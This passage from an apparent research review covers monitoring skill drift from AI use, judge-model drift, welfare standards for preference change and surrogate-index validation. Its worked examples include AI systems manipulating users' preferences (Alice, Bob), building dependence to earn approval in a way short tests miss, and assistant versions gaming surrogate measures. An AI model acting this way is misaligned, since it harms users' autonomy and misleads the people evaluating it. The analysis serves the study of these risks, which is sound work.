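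A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. With $k = 0.25$, a threshold of 3.34 gives a false alarm about once every 50 readings and detects a sudden drop of half a standard deviation in about 11. Raising the threshold to 8.585 makes false alarms 20 times rarer, while the delay grows to about 31 readings, less than three times as long. This is usually worth the longer delay, and a hospital that tracks many skills needs the higher threshold because false alarms add up across measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes common settings of $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, which by the same approximation give a false alarm about every 340 readings. With these settings, someone who checked 50 skills every day would get roughly one false alarm a week.

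### When the change is a slope

For a sudden jump of known size, the best allowance is half the jump. A slope has no single size, since the gap from normal is small at first and keeps growing. The software documentation by Knoth, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, reproduces delays that F. F. Gan calculated in 1992 for a CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$:

| Change per period, in standard deviations | Average periods until the alarm | Total change by then |
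|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 261 | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 76.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 21.4 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 6.95 | 3.48 |

The hospital's decline sets off the alarm after about 21 periods. Slower drift takes longer to find but has done less damage by then. The top row is less useful than it looks, because this CUSUM would also raise a false alarm about every 740 periods with no drift. The choice of allowance hardly matters for the hospital's slope. Knoth's later figures for three allowances, with thresholds set so that false alarms are equally rare, show delays between 21.6 and 22.7 periods.

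Tests designed to detect slopes give more weight to later readings, where the gap should be larger. In *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) found that one such test performed best overall against steady trends when false alarms had to be very rare.

Cao and colleagues' test also allows for a decline that affects only some of the series, which is likely if some people rely on AI much more than others. Suppose ten staff in a hundred lose skill at 0.05 per period. The team average falls by only 0.005 per period. Even though averaging cuts the noise to a tenth, the expected signal takes 22 periods to reach three standard errors. Someone who knew which ten to watch would need 10 periods. In practice nobody knows, so the test has to search for them, which loses some of that advantage.

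All of these delays are calculated for independent noise, but one difficult month often follows another. Bourazas shows that if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, a CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and run the test on the prediction errors. The same correlation would increase the fitted line's detection delay from 36 periods to about 51.

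### Checking after every reading

Someone who fits a new line every period and stops at the first striking result has many chances to mistake noise for a trend. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be for the software that companies use to monitor AI products. A standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

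One solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets that quality has fallen. Scores run from 0 to 1 and normally average 0.7. After each score $x$, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + 0.5\,(0.7 - x)$$

The monitor starts with \$1 and bets that the average score has fallen below 0.7. A score of 0.5 increases its money by 10%, and a score of 0.9 reduces it by 10%. If the average is still 0.7, the bets are fair and the money has no tendency to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of a fair game ever turning \$1 into \$20 is at most one in 20. The monitor can therefore check its money after every score, indefinitely, and sound the alarm at \$20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In Li's comparison, a test of this kind gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and still detected most of the real changes.

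A gambler who plays for years before anything changes may have little money left when it does. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) deals with changes that start at an unknown time. Its method limits the average rate of false alarms and needs few assumptions about the shape of the noise. The bets still have to be fair given everything that came before, so a run of difficult months can break the guarantee here too.

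The guarantee also normally requires the monitor to choose its measure in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) objects that a team learns what to look for as the data come in. This is a problem for detecting trajectory drift, because few people would know before deployment which ability will fade. A team that switches measures during monitoring can start a new bet on the new measure, but it cannot count the data that prompted the switch as evidence.

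### Early warnings of tipping points

Some researchers hope to detect trouble before the average moves much at all. The idea applies to systems with a tipping point, such as the stock of general knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. As such a system approaches the threshold, it usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. A simple version is

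$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ is the distance from the normal level, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\phi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. The variance of $x$ is the variance of the shocks divided by $1 - \phi^2$. If $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven periods to halve instead of one, and the variance roughly quadruples. Each reading also resembles the previous one more closely. Rising variance and rising correlation between neighbouring readings are therefore the standard warning signs.

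The two warning signs depend on a system recovering more slowly from disturbances as it nears a threshold. A sudden shock can push a system past the threshold with no slowing beforehand, and a smooth decline may involve no threshold at all. In the worked example of Caosun and Aral's model, skill recovers from a disturbance at the same rate throughout, so a worker could lose an eighth of her skill without either warning sign appearing.

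The signs have also done poorly on natural systems observed for decades. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Only four showed an abrupt change of the kind the theory covers. Most indicators did no better than chance, even with the data processing that favoured them most.

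Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, had a cleaner test, with five beehives that collapsed from a mite infestation and five that survived. They scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, where guessing would give 50%. Variance scored 32% with daily temperatures and 53% with readings every 20 minutes. The correlation between neighbouring readings scored 48% and 38%. The fall in average temperature did best, at 57% and 66%. These figures are rough because ten hives give only 25 pairs, but the warning signs also did poorly in the researchers' simulations. Even in a model with a tipping point, they took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and a year of data was never enough.

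Short records can produce false warnings. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Ang Li simulated series of 18 observations, each with a sudden change. Variance rose before the change about 73% of the time, whether the change was tiny or huge, which suggests the test was picking up noise.

The most encouraging finding about people comes from *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which reports slowing down in 88.2% of students before they left their studies. The figure is impressive only if the rate is much lower among students who stayed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cautions that researchers can find apparent warnings when they look back from a known collapse. The student study also notes that people, unlike lakes, make decisions, and that a family crisis or a move can happen too quickly for any warning to appear.

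The successful use closest to AI is in drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) found that the same indicators could track a damaged drone's approach to instability without a model of how it flies. They suggest self-driving cars as another application. A drone corrects itself many times a second, so evidence about its recovery builds up quickly, whereas a quarterly skill test would provide 40 readings in ten years. No published study appears to have tested these signals on data from people who use AI. A hospital would probably learn more by measuring recovery directly, such as by timing how fast planners regain their speed during a month without the tool.

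### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, which could be the people, the cases they handle or the instrument that measures them. Changes in the instrument are a growing problem because companies often use one language model to score the output of another, and the scoring model can change without notice. Yitao Li's solution is to keep a set of 200 old items with fixed human scores and have the current scoring model repeatedly re-score them alongside new work. A decline in the product can't affect the old items, so if the model's scores for them move, the scoring model has changed.

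Re-scoring old items worked well when Li replaced the judge with a newer version, and the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt made the product look worse, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs. But the check has to be fast enough. In a test that artificially changed the judge, used only 50 old items and re-scored them less often, the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A hospital could run the same check by mixing old treatment plans into the pile its examiners grade and comparing the new marks with the original ones.

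Even a perfect instrument wouldn't show why people changed. One check is whether the decline began when the AI arrived, but the start of a decline is hard to date. The usual CUSUM estimate is the first reading after the total was last at zero. In Bourazas's example, that is the eighth reading, although the real shift came at the eleventh. If the hospital had introduced AI just before the eleventh reading, the decline would seem to have begun before the AI arrived. Dating is even harder when there are two causes. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows a series whose slope changes at times 400 and 600. A method that looks for one change puts it at 500, when nothing happened.

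The hospital needs a comparison path to attribute a change in the measure to AI. A holdout group of staff who work without AI provides one, and the hospital would then monitor the gap between staff with and without AI instead of a single group's results. If the noise in the two groups is independent, the gap is noisier than either group alone, and the fitted line takes 45 periods to detect the trend instead of 36. If the groups share most of their noise, because the same difficult patients or winter rush affects both, subtraction removes the shared noise and shortens the wait. Detection takes fewer than 36 periods once the correlation between the groups' noise is above 0.5.

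Monitoring the gap also catches a loss of skill that ordinary learning offsets. Suppose trainees would normally gain 0.05 standard deviations of skill each period, but those who use AI stay level. A CUSUM on the AI users' results alone has no decline to detect, but after 36 periods the gap is 1.8 standard deviations.

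## Deciding whether a change is a harm

A hospital that compares planners with and without AI may find that the AI users have lost skill. To call that a harm, the hospital must also decide which goals matter and which path to compare with. The formula for the trajectory effect uses one measure of welfare, $w$, for the whole path, as if people wanted the same things at the end as at the beginning.

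*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In its main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. In a more troubling version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she approves of a result that would have horrified her at the start.

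Carroll and colleagues model a person's goals as a state variable that the AI can change. In one example, Bob would originally rate each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. No way of running the system is best by both his original and his new goals, and more data about Bob would not help. The same numbers could describe a child who dislikes the piano until lessons lead her to enjoy it, and many people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can judge two such cases differently even though the mathematics is the same.

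### Four standards

One option is to judge a path by the goals people had before they used the AI, since the AI cannot have shaped them. This works well when someone starts with a clear aim, such as finishing a thesis, or knows that temptation will be a problem. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes both situations from a harder one, where an intervention creates the preferences that people later use to judge it.

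Judging changes by a person's prior goals can make ordinary growth look like a failure. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Serving prior goals can also change people in ways they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

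Judging a change by the goals people hold afterwards takes account of what they have learned. A graduate usually knows more about the value of a degree than an applicant does. But an AI can also do well on this standard by making people easier to please, and Carroll and colleagues say the standard gives "carte blanche" for influence. The philosopher Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Somebody may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that after some life-changing decisions, people might be happy whichever option they had chosen. In that case, their later satisfaction gives no reason to prefer either option.

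Pettigrew's alternative is to combine the judgements of a person's different selves, giving each a weight. If Bob's earlier self rates a change at −100 and his later self rates it at +100, whether the change counts as a harm depends entirely on the weights. The combined rating is positive whenever the later self gets more than half the weight.

A third approach asks people whether they regret what happened. This differs from measuring present satisfaction because people can like where they ended up and still object to how they got there. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how strongly people would, in hindsight, prefer a readily available alternative to the path they took. Anderson and colleagues would also use regret in training, by favouring whole conversations that leave people with less regret.

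People tend to feel regret late, and whether they report it can depend on when they are asked. Regret can also understate harm even when nobody has manipulated them. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. People who ask a chatbot for advice often have such preferences. Widespread regret is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a lack of regret is weaker evidence that there is none.

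The remaining standard avoids asking what people want. It looks at capacities that are useful for almost any goal, such as working unaided, noticing errors or being able to stop using the AI. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn this idea into a formula. Let $C_g$ be a person's chance of attaining goal $g$ if they pursue it, reduced for delay. Their power is

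$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

A person who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has a power of 3. If the chance of attaining each goal falls to a half, their power falls to 1. Calculating this does not require knowing which of the eight goals the person wants, or whether that will change.

People can still disagree about which goals to list. The formula gives every goal equal weight, so a choice between eight brands of soap counts as much as a choice between eight careers. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover every possible state of the world, partly because agreeing on a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. Evaluators can't test every possible state, so in practice they must pick a few capacities and defend their choice. The ability to plan treatment unaided is easy to defend because patients may need it when the software fails, but the ability to spell unaided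 is harder to defend.

Since each standard can mislead, an evaluator also needs to know how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes that an AI should respect, such as those reflecting well-formed preferences, from changes that it might ignore because the person did not consider all the information. Kanwal and Tran suggest a test for changes that come about through people's beliefs: an AI should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Bob's conversion would fail this test if the conspiracy theories are false, while the child's love of the piano would pass. Derek's miserable career as a poet would also pass, because it involves no factual error about the world.

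### An index of lost control

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, combines prior goals with a measure of capacity. The model describes an AI that can only give advice. A person follows that advice in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some messages, such as flattering ones, raise $\varepsilon$. The disempowerment index at time $t$ is

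$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

$V^{\text{alone}}(x_0)$ is the most value the person could have secured without the AI, starting from their original situation $x_0$. $V_t$ is the value of the actual path from time $t$ onwards, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance events. Both values are measured by the person's initial goals.

Oberman divides the index into two losses and a credit. The first loss is displacement, a worse situation that would remain even if the person stopped listening to the AI, such as having spent their savings. The second is the value the person can no longer guarantee because some of their decisions follow whatever the AI recommends. The credit reflects how much better the AI's actual advice is than the worst it could give.

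Suppose a task is worth 1 when done properly, and a person working alone always does it properly. If they follow advice 30% of the time, they can guarantee only 0.7 per task. If the adviser always recommends the worthless option, the index is 0.3 per task. If it always recommends the right option, the credit cancels the loss and the index is zero, but the guarantee is still 0.7. An evaluator should report both figures, because the index measures harm under the advice people actually receive, and the guarantee shows how exposed they would be if that advice got worse.

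The model deliberately leaves out changes in a person's goals. If those goals did change, the index could count healthy growth as a loss because it would still measure the person against their original goals. The model also holds unaided ability constant, so it would not detect a dosimetrist's loss of skill. Oberman acknowledges both gaps. The index measures only one kind of drift, a growing habit of following advice, so an evaluator would need separate measures for changes in skill and goals.

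### When losing a skill means losing power

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, giving the example of a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Their study of Claude conversations therefore counted only some lost skills as disempowering.

Oberman reaches a different conclusion about an example with similar technology. A driver asks an AI assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver takes every turn it suggests and could not work out the route alone. The driver's goals have not changed, but Oberman counts the habit of never overruling the assistant as a loss of control.

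The two examples are compatible if the sailor can still tell when GPS is wrong. People who lose a skill also lose power if they need that skill to notice or correct a bad result, or if the tool might become unavailable and they have no adequate substitute. A dosimetrist who can no longer recognise a bad plan has lost power even if the AI works perfectly. One who has merely become slower at making plans by hand has lost power only if the hospital may need manual plans and can't get them quickly any other way. Testing only manual speed could therefore overstate the harm and miss a more serious decline in judgement.

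### Choosing the comparison

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's goals with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines. For an AI tutor, the right comparison might be a human tutor, since education is supposed to change people. They also warn that a baseline in which the AI does nothing is inadequate when existing preferences include something harmful, such as an addiction. An AI that helped a smoker quit would have a large influence on the smoker's preferences, so a limit on influence alone could forbid that help.

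Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, under which an AI may act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. This protects every such version, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably lead to inaction in many real situations too.

The same comparison is more useful for sorting findings than for controlling an AI. If a person's earlier and later selves would both judge a change worse than having had no AI, the evaluator has a strong case for harm. If the two selves disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement and explain what caused the change.

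### Horizons and discount rates

Even a fixed goal and baseline do not settle the matter. Suppose an AI system makes somebody better off by 2 units a year for five years and worse off by 1 unit a year from then on. The table gives the total effect, with later years discounted at different rates:

| Discount rate | After 5 years | After 15 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
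| 5% | +8.7 | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| 10% | +7.6 | +3.8 | +2.3 |

At a 10% discount rate, the total stays positive however long the evaluator waits, much as the discounted total did in Caosun and Aral's worked example. Two evaluators who agree on every yearly figure could still disagree about whether the system did harm.

Inferring the discount rate from people's behaviour doesn't make the choice of rate neutral. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often plan to wait for a better reward, then take the immediate one when the time comes to choose. A rate based on those last-minute choices would build into the standard the impatience that people may want help overcoming.

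The date at which discounting starts matters too. In one of Oberman's examples, a person starts in a situation worth 1 per round, and an AI has a 5% chance each round of moving them permanently into a situation worth nothing. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, the person loses 31% of the value they would have had without the AI, calculated from the start. If each round counts only 1% less, they lose 83%. But Oberman's index recalculates the value from each new date onward, so the loss it measures eventually approaches 100% in both cases. Somebody deciding whether to adopt the AI would want the calculation from the start, while somebody living with the result would care more about the later one.

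A longer horizon can also make harmful influence look better. If we score each exposure by the goals Bob holds at the time, his total is −100 after one exposure, zero after two and +100 after three. A longer horizon makes clickbait, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, look worse, because its harm appears only later. Extending an evaluation therefore reveals some slow harms, but it also gives an AI time to change the people who judge it.

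The AI's incentives can change just as abruptly. In a worked example by Oberman, an AI earns approval each round and can send a message that builds dependence. The message reduces approval by 0.1 units immediately, then adds 0.01 in every later round, with each round's approval counting 5% less than the last. The later gains come to about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is too little to offset the initial loss, but 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is enough. A 15-round test of this system would find no attempt to build dependence.

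### People below the average

Judging a change by its average effect is another value judgement. If 80 of 100 users gain 2 units each and the other 20 lose 5 each, the average gain is 0.6 units. Whether the change is acceptable depends on how much the minority's losses should count against everyone else's gains.

Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power. Their formula for a group is

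$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets the weight on inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people who each have a power of 3 give the group a score of 2. If one rises to 5 and the other falls to 1, their average is unchanged but the group's score drops to 0.91. However powerful the first person becomes, the score can never rise above 1 while the second stays where they are. Someone who thinks that large gains to many people can justify a loss to one would reject this formula, but an ordinary average is no more neutral.

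Averages can also hide changes in what people want. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between expected preferences with the AI and expected preferences on the baseline path. If an evaluator applied this measure to a whole population, an AI that pushed half its users towards one extreme and half towards the other could score zero.

Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing results across groups, particularly which groups receive agreement, disagreement or refusal. An evaluator with a randomised holdout can also compare the lowest-scoring tenth of AI users with the lowest-scoring tenth of the holdout. If that tenth of AI users scores lower, and the difference is too large to be chance, the AI must have made somebody worse off. The comparison cannot identify those people, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the AI. Matching results would not prove that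 nobody was made worse off, since gains for some people can offset losses for others.

### Who chooses the standard

Every standard except present approval can lead an AI to resist what a user asks for now. Critics call this paternalism, because developers would be imposing their own view of a good life. Sharma and colleagues partly share this concern. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement can disempower them even when the aim is to help.

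Some people may also want to hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority, and that users could be rating potentially disempowering conversations highly because they really want to defer. Such users might do badly on a test of independent capacity even though they are getting what they want.

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps them think, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role. Anderson and colleagues concede that the defaults, labels and framing of these options would still steer people, and say that auditors should examine all three.

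Letting people choose answers much of the objection, but it does not settle which of their choices should prevail. Alice chose a strict assistant and later overruled it. If her override takes effect at once, the assistant always follows her present wishes, and if she cannot override it, it follows her past ones. For fast food, a one-day delay would be a reasonable compromise, since it would keep her from acting on a passing craving but not on a lasting change of mind. For slower changes, users could choose a standard before they start and review it at fixed dates, with their earlier answers in front of them.

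Measuring a change is also less intrusive than preventing it. If a hospital tells a dosimetrist that she has become less accurate at judging treatment plans, she can still decide whether she minds. But her patients rely on her to catch bad plans, so the change may harm them even if she doesn't mind it.

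## Validating a measure before the late outcomes exist

A hospital that has decided a loss of judgement among its planners would be a harm needs to detect that loss while it is still small. It therefore has to rely on surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for late outcomes, and it needs reasons to trust them before anyone can check them against those outcomes.

### Predicting late effects from early measurements

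*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome, using two datasets. The first comes from a new experiment and includes who received the treatment and everyone's early measurements, but the late outcome has not happened yet. The second comes from older records, which include the same early measurements and the late outcome but not who received the treatment.

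Write $A$ for the treatment (1 for people given the AI, 0 for the control group), $M$ for the early measurements, $X$ for background facts such as age and experience, and $Y$ for the late outcome. From the older records, researchers estimate

$$m(M, X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M, X]$$

which is the average late outcome among people with the same early measurements and background. This is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the new experiment, and the predicted late effect is the average index in the AI group minus the average in the control group. In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each early measurement by its weight in the older records. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and those points go with \$100 and \$50 of later yearly earnings respectively, the predicted effect is $4 \times 100 + 2 \times 50 = 500$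 dollars a year.

The prediction equals the true late effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, $\perp$ means "is independent of", $M(1)$ and $Y(1)$ are a person's results with the AI, $M(0)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same person's results without it, and $P$ indicates whether a person is in the experiment or the older records.

| Assumption | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised treatment | $A \perp (M(0), M(1), Y(0), Y(1)) \mid X$ | Chance decides who gets the AI |
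| No bypass (surrogacy) | $A \perp Y \mid M, X$ | Among people with the same early measurements, AI users and others do equally well later |
| Unchanged link (comparability) | $P \perp Y \mid M, X$ | The same early measurements lead to the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the records |

The older records must also include people whose early measurements resemble those of people in the experiment. Random assignment satisfies the treatment assumption, but the no-bypass and unchanged-link assumptions are harder to defend. Neither data set records both a person's treatment and their late outcome, and Athey and colleagues prove that such data can never contradict the three assumptions taken together.

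One test of predicting late outcomes from early ones used a Californian job-training programme whose results over nine years were already known. In Riverside, 5,445 welfare recipients had been randomly assigned to the programme or a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's late outcomes and built a predictive index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. Using Riverside's first six quarters, the index predicted that the programme would raise average employment over the nine years by 6.1 percentage points. The actual increase was 6.4 points. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would continue unchanged gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the real effect faded.

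The match is good, but it somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which supply about 2 of the 6.4 points. The unchanged-link assumption also failed a direct test: people in Riverside ended up with slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early record. An index can therefore give nearly the right answer even when one of its assumptions is false. Without the no-bypass assumption, the same data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so most of the estimate's precision comes from that assumption.

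### The surrogate paradox

In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and higher surrogate scores are associated with better late outcomes, yet the treatment makes the late outcome worse. Suppose a firm has records of staff who worked without AI. Each weekly hour of practice by hand added 4 points to their score on an unaided skill test two years later. Staff who practised more also did better at their daily tasks, so a task score 10 points higher in the first months was associated with a score 5 points higher on the later skill test. The firm then gives AI to a random half of its new staff.

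| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early task score | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Weekly hours of practice by hand | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Later skill predicted from the task score | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Later skill predicted from practice | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Actual later skill | 60 | 52 | −8 |

Task scores predicted later skill because practice raised both. AI raises the score without the practice. Somebody who scores 70 by hand will later have a skill of 65, while somebody who scores 70 with AI will have a skill of 52. This difference at the same score violates the no-bypass assumption.

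Recording practice would have solved the problem here, provided some earlier staff had practised as little as eight hours a week. If AI cut practice to one hour a week and nobody in the records had practised so little, the firm would have to guess what happens at that level.

The best-known case in medicine involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and regulators approved drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned heart-attack survivors to such drugs or a placebo, after checking that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats. More of the people on the drugs died. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, write that the mistake had cost thousands of lives by the time researchers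 discovered it. Measuring irregular beats more carefully would not have helped, because the drugs did suppress them. The usual explanation is that the drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms, an effect the measure did not capture.

Other surrogates have worked. Regulators approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia because it improved blood measurements, and later studies found that patients lived longer. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes an intermediate case, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which reduced plaque in the brain but had no effect on how patients fared. All three treatments clearly improved their surrogates, so no one could have predicted from the size of the early improvement which would succeed.

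### How slow drift strains the assumptions

The firm in the example failed to measure practice, but measuring the right state variable isn't always enough. In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker's unaided skill is about 0.6% lower after eight weeks of AI use. Suppose researchers measure that fall perfectly and predict the late loss from the records of earlier workers who were 0.6% behind. Those workers had no AI, so they kept practising and closed seven-eighths of the gap within 6.9 years. The index would therefore predict a late loss of less than 0.1%. The actual loss by then is 11%, because AI use keeps lowering skill after the early measurement.

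Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for any permanent change to a product, since the change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. Researchers could instead estimate how the state changes from one period to the next while people use the AI, then project it forward. This replaces the no-bypass assumption with another strong one, that researchers have measured the whole state and that it will keep changing by the same rule.

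Hidden differences between people can also mislead the index, even if the treatment works entirely through the early measurement. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a simple case:

$$M = A + U, \qquad Y = M + U$$

Researchers don't observe $U$ here. If $M$ is use of an app in the first week and $Y$ is use a year later, $U$ could be a person's free time. Substituting gives $Y = A + 2U$, so the treatment raises late use by 1. In older records without the treatment, $M = U$ and $Y = 2M$. An index learned from those records predicts a late effect of 2, twice the true effect, because it attributes the effect of free time to early use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can produce a full surrogate paradox, with higher engagement now and lower retention later.

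Older records can also exaggerate late effects when early success led to further help. If a hospital gave extra training to planners who did well in their first months, the index would count the benefit of that training as an effect of their early scores. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this problem and proposes estimating the effects of the later help separately.

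Changes to the AI during a study make it less plausible that the link between the score and later skill stays the same. If the older records come from people whose assistant made frequent mistakes, a high score meant that the user could find and fix them. With a more accurate assistant, a user can get the same score without that ability, so the score predicts later skill less well. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the result applies to the particular sequence of models that people used. Random assignment also covers only people who enrol. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments contain too many highly active users and may miss occasional users altogether.

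A surrogate can fail when people start using it as a target. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, but the figure would then no longer predict day-60 engagement. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, and suggest adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate. Similarly, a team judged on its users' unaided test scores could have the assistant coach users on the test's questions.

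Choosing versions by their surrogate scores makes this worse. Suppose a company tries 100 versions of an assistant. Of these, 95 raise the surrogate by 1 point and also improve the late outcome. The other five raise the surrogate by 3 points but worsen the late outcome, because they exploit something the surrogate leaves out. A company that launches the highest-scoring version will always choose one of the harmful five, even though the surrogate has the right sign 95% of the time. The low base rate of reversals on platforms therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

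### Lessons from platforms

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. One or a few are enough to check how well an existing index forecasts. Learning the index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have enough.

Chance can also make early and late effects look related. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have more clicks and more later visits even if the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments with weak effects, this shared noise makes clicks look like a good predictor of later visits. The same pattern appears when analysts shuffle the group labels at random, which rules out any real effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late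 effect in the other.

Surrogates transfer poorly between kinds of change. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about a change in ranking, and could become outdated even for later notification experiments. At least one participant thought that broad measures could carry over. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by comparing experiments that work through the same mechanism. An index from trials of tutors that give hints might then be useful for another tutor that gives hints, but not for an assistant that writes the answer. Companies also end most of the obviously bad tests early, so an index that has predicted benefits well may have been tested on few harms.

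Confidence intervals around a surrogate index can be far too narrow. The index is a prediction, and predictions vary less from person to person than real outcomes do. If the early measurements explain 4% of the variation in the late outcome, the predictions have a fifth of its standard deviation, since $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. With plentiful older records, the interval will be about a fifth as wide as one based on the real outcome. The narrower interval is valid only if the assumptions hold. In the Riverside data, an index based on a single quarter predicted a rise in employment of 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.7, but the true rise was 6.4 points.

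The participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records. At Pandora, observational estimates of the long-run effect of advertisements were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. The participants also found that elaborate indices seldom improved much on the short-run version of the outcome. They judged mainly by whether an index and the short-run outcome led to the same decision. The early employment effect in Riverside also did well by that standard, although it was nearly twice the true average. For an AI system that might erode skill, the short-run version of the outcome is how well people perform early on *without* the tool, not their early output with it.

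### Repairs and what they assume

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes, such as motivation, that can raise both early and late results. It corrects for a hidden cause using two kinds of indirect evidence about it. The first must reflect the hidden cause without responding to the treatment or the early results, as a test taken before a training programme might. The second may respond to the treatment but must not affect the late outcome once the early results and the hidden cause are accounted for. A survey of participants' confidence after the programme might qualify. Researchers can then use how the two relate to each other and to the late outcome to remove the part of the link between early and late results that the hidden cause produces.

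In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. Researchers must find both kinds of evidence and argue that each meets its conditions. The link between early and late results must still be the same in both data sets once the hidden cause is included. Hung and Chen also keep the assumption that the treatment has no direct effect on the late outcome. Their method could therefore correct for motivated staff who both score well and learn more, but it would still miss the firm's loss of skill, which comes from practice that nobody recorded.

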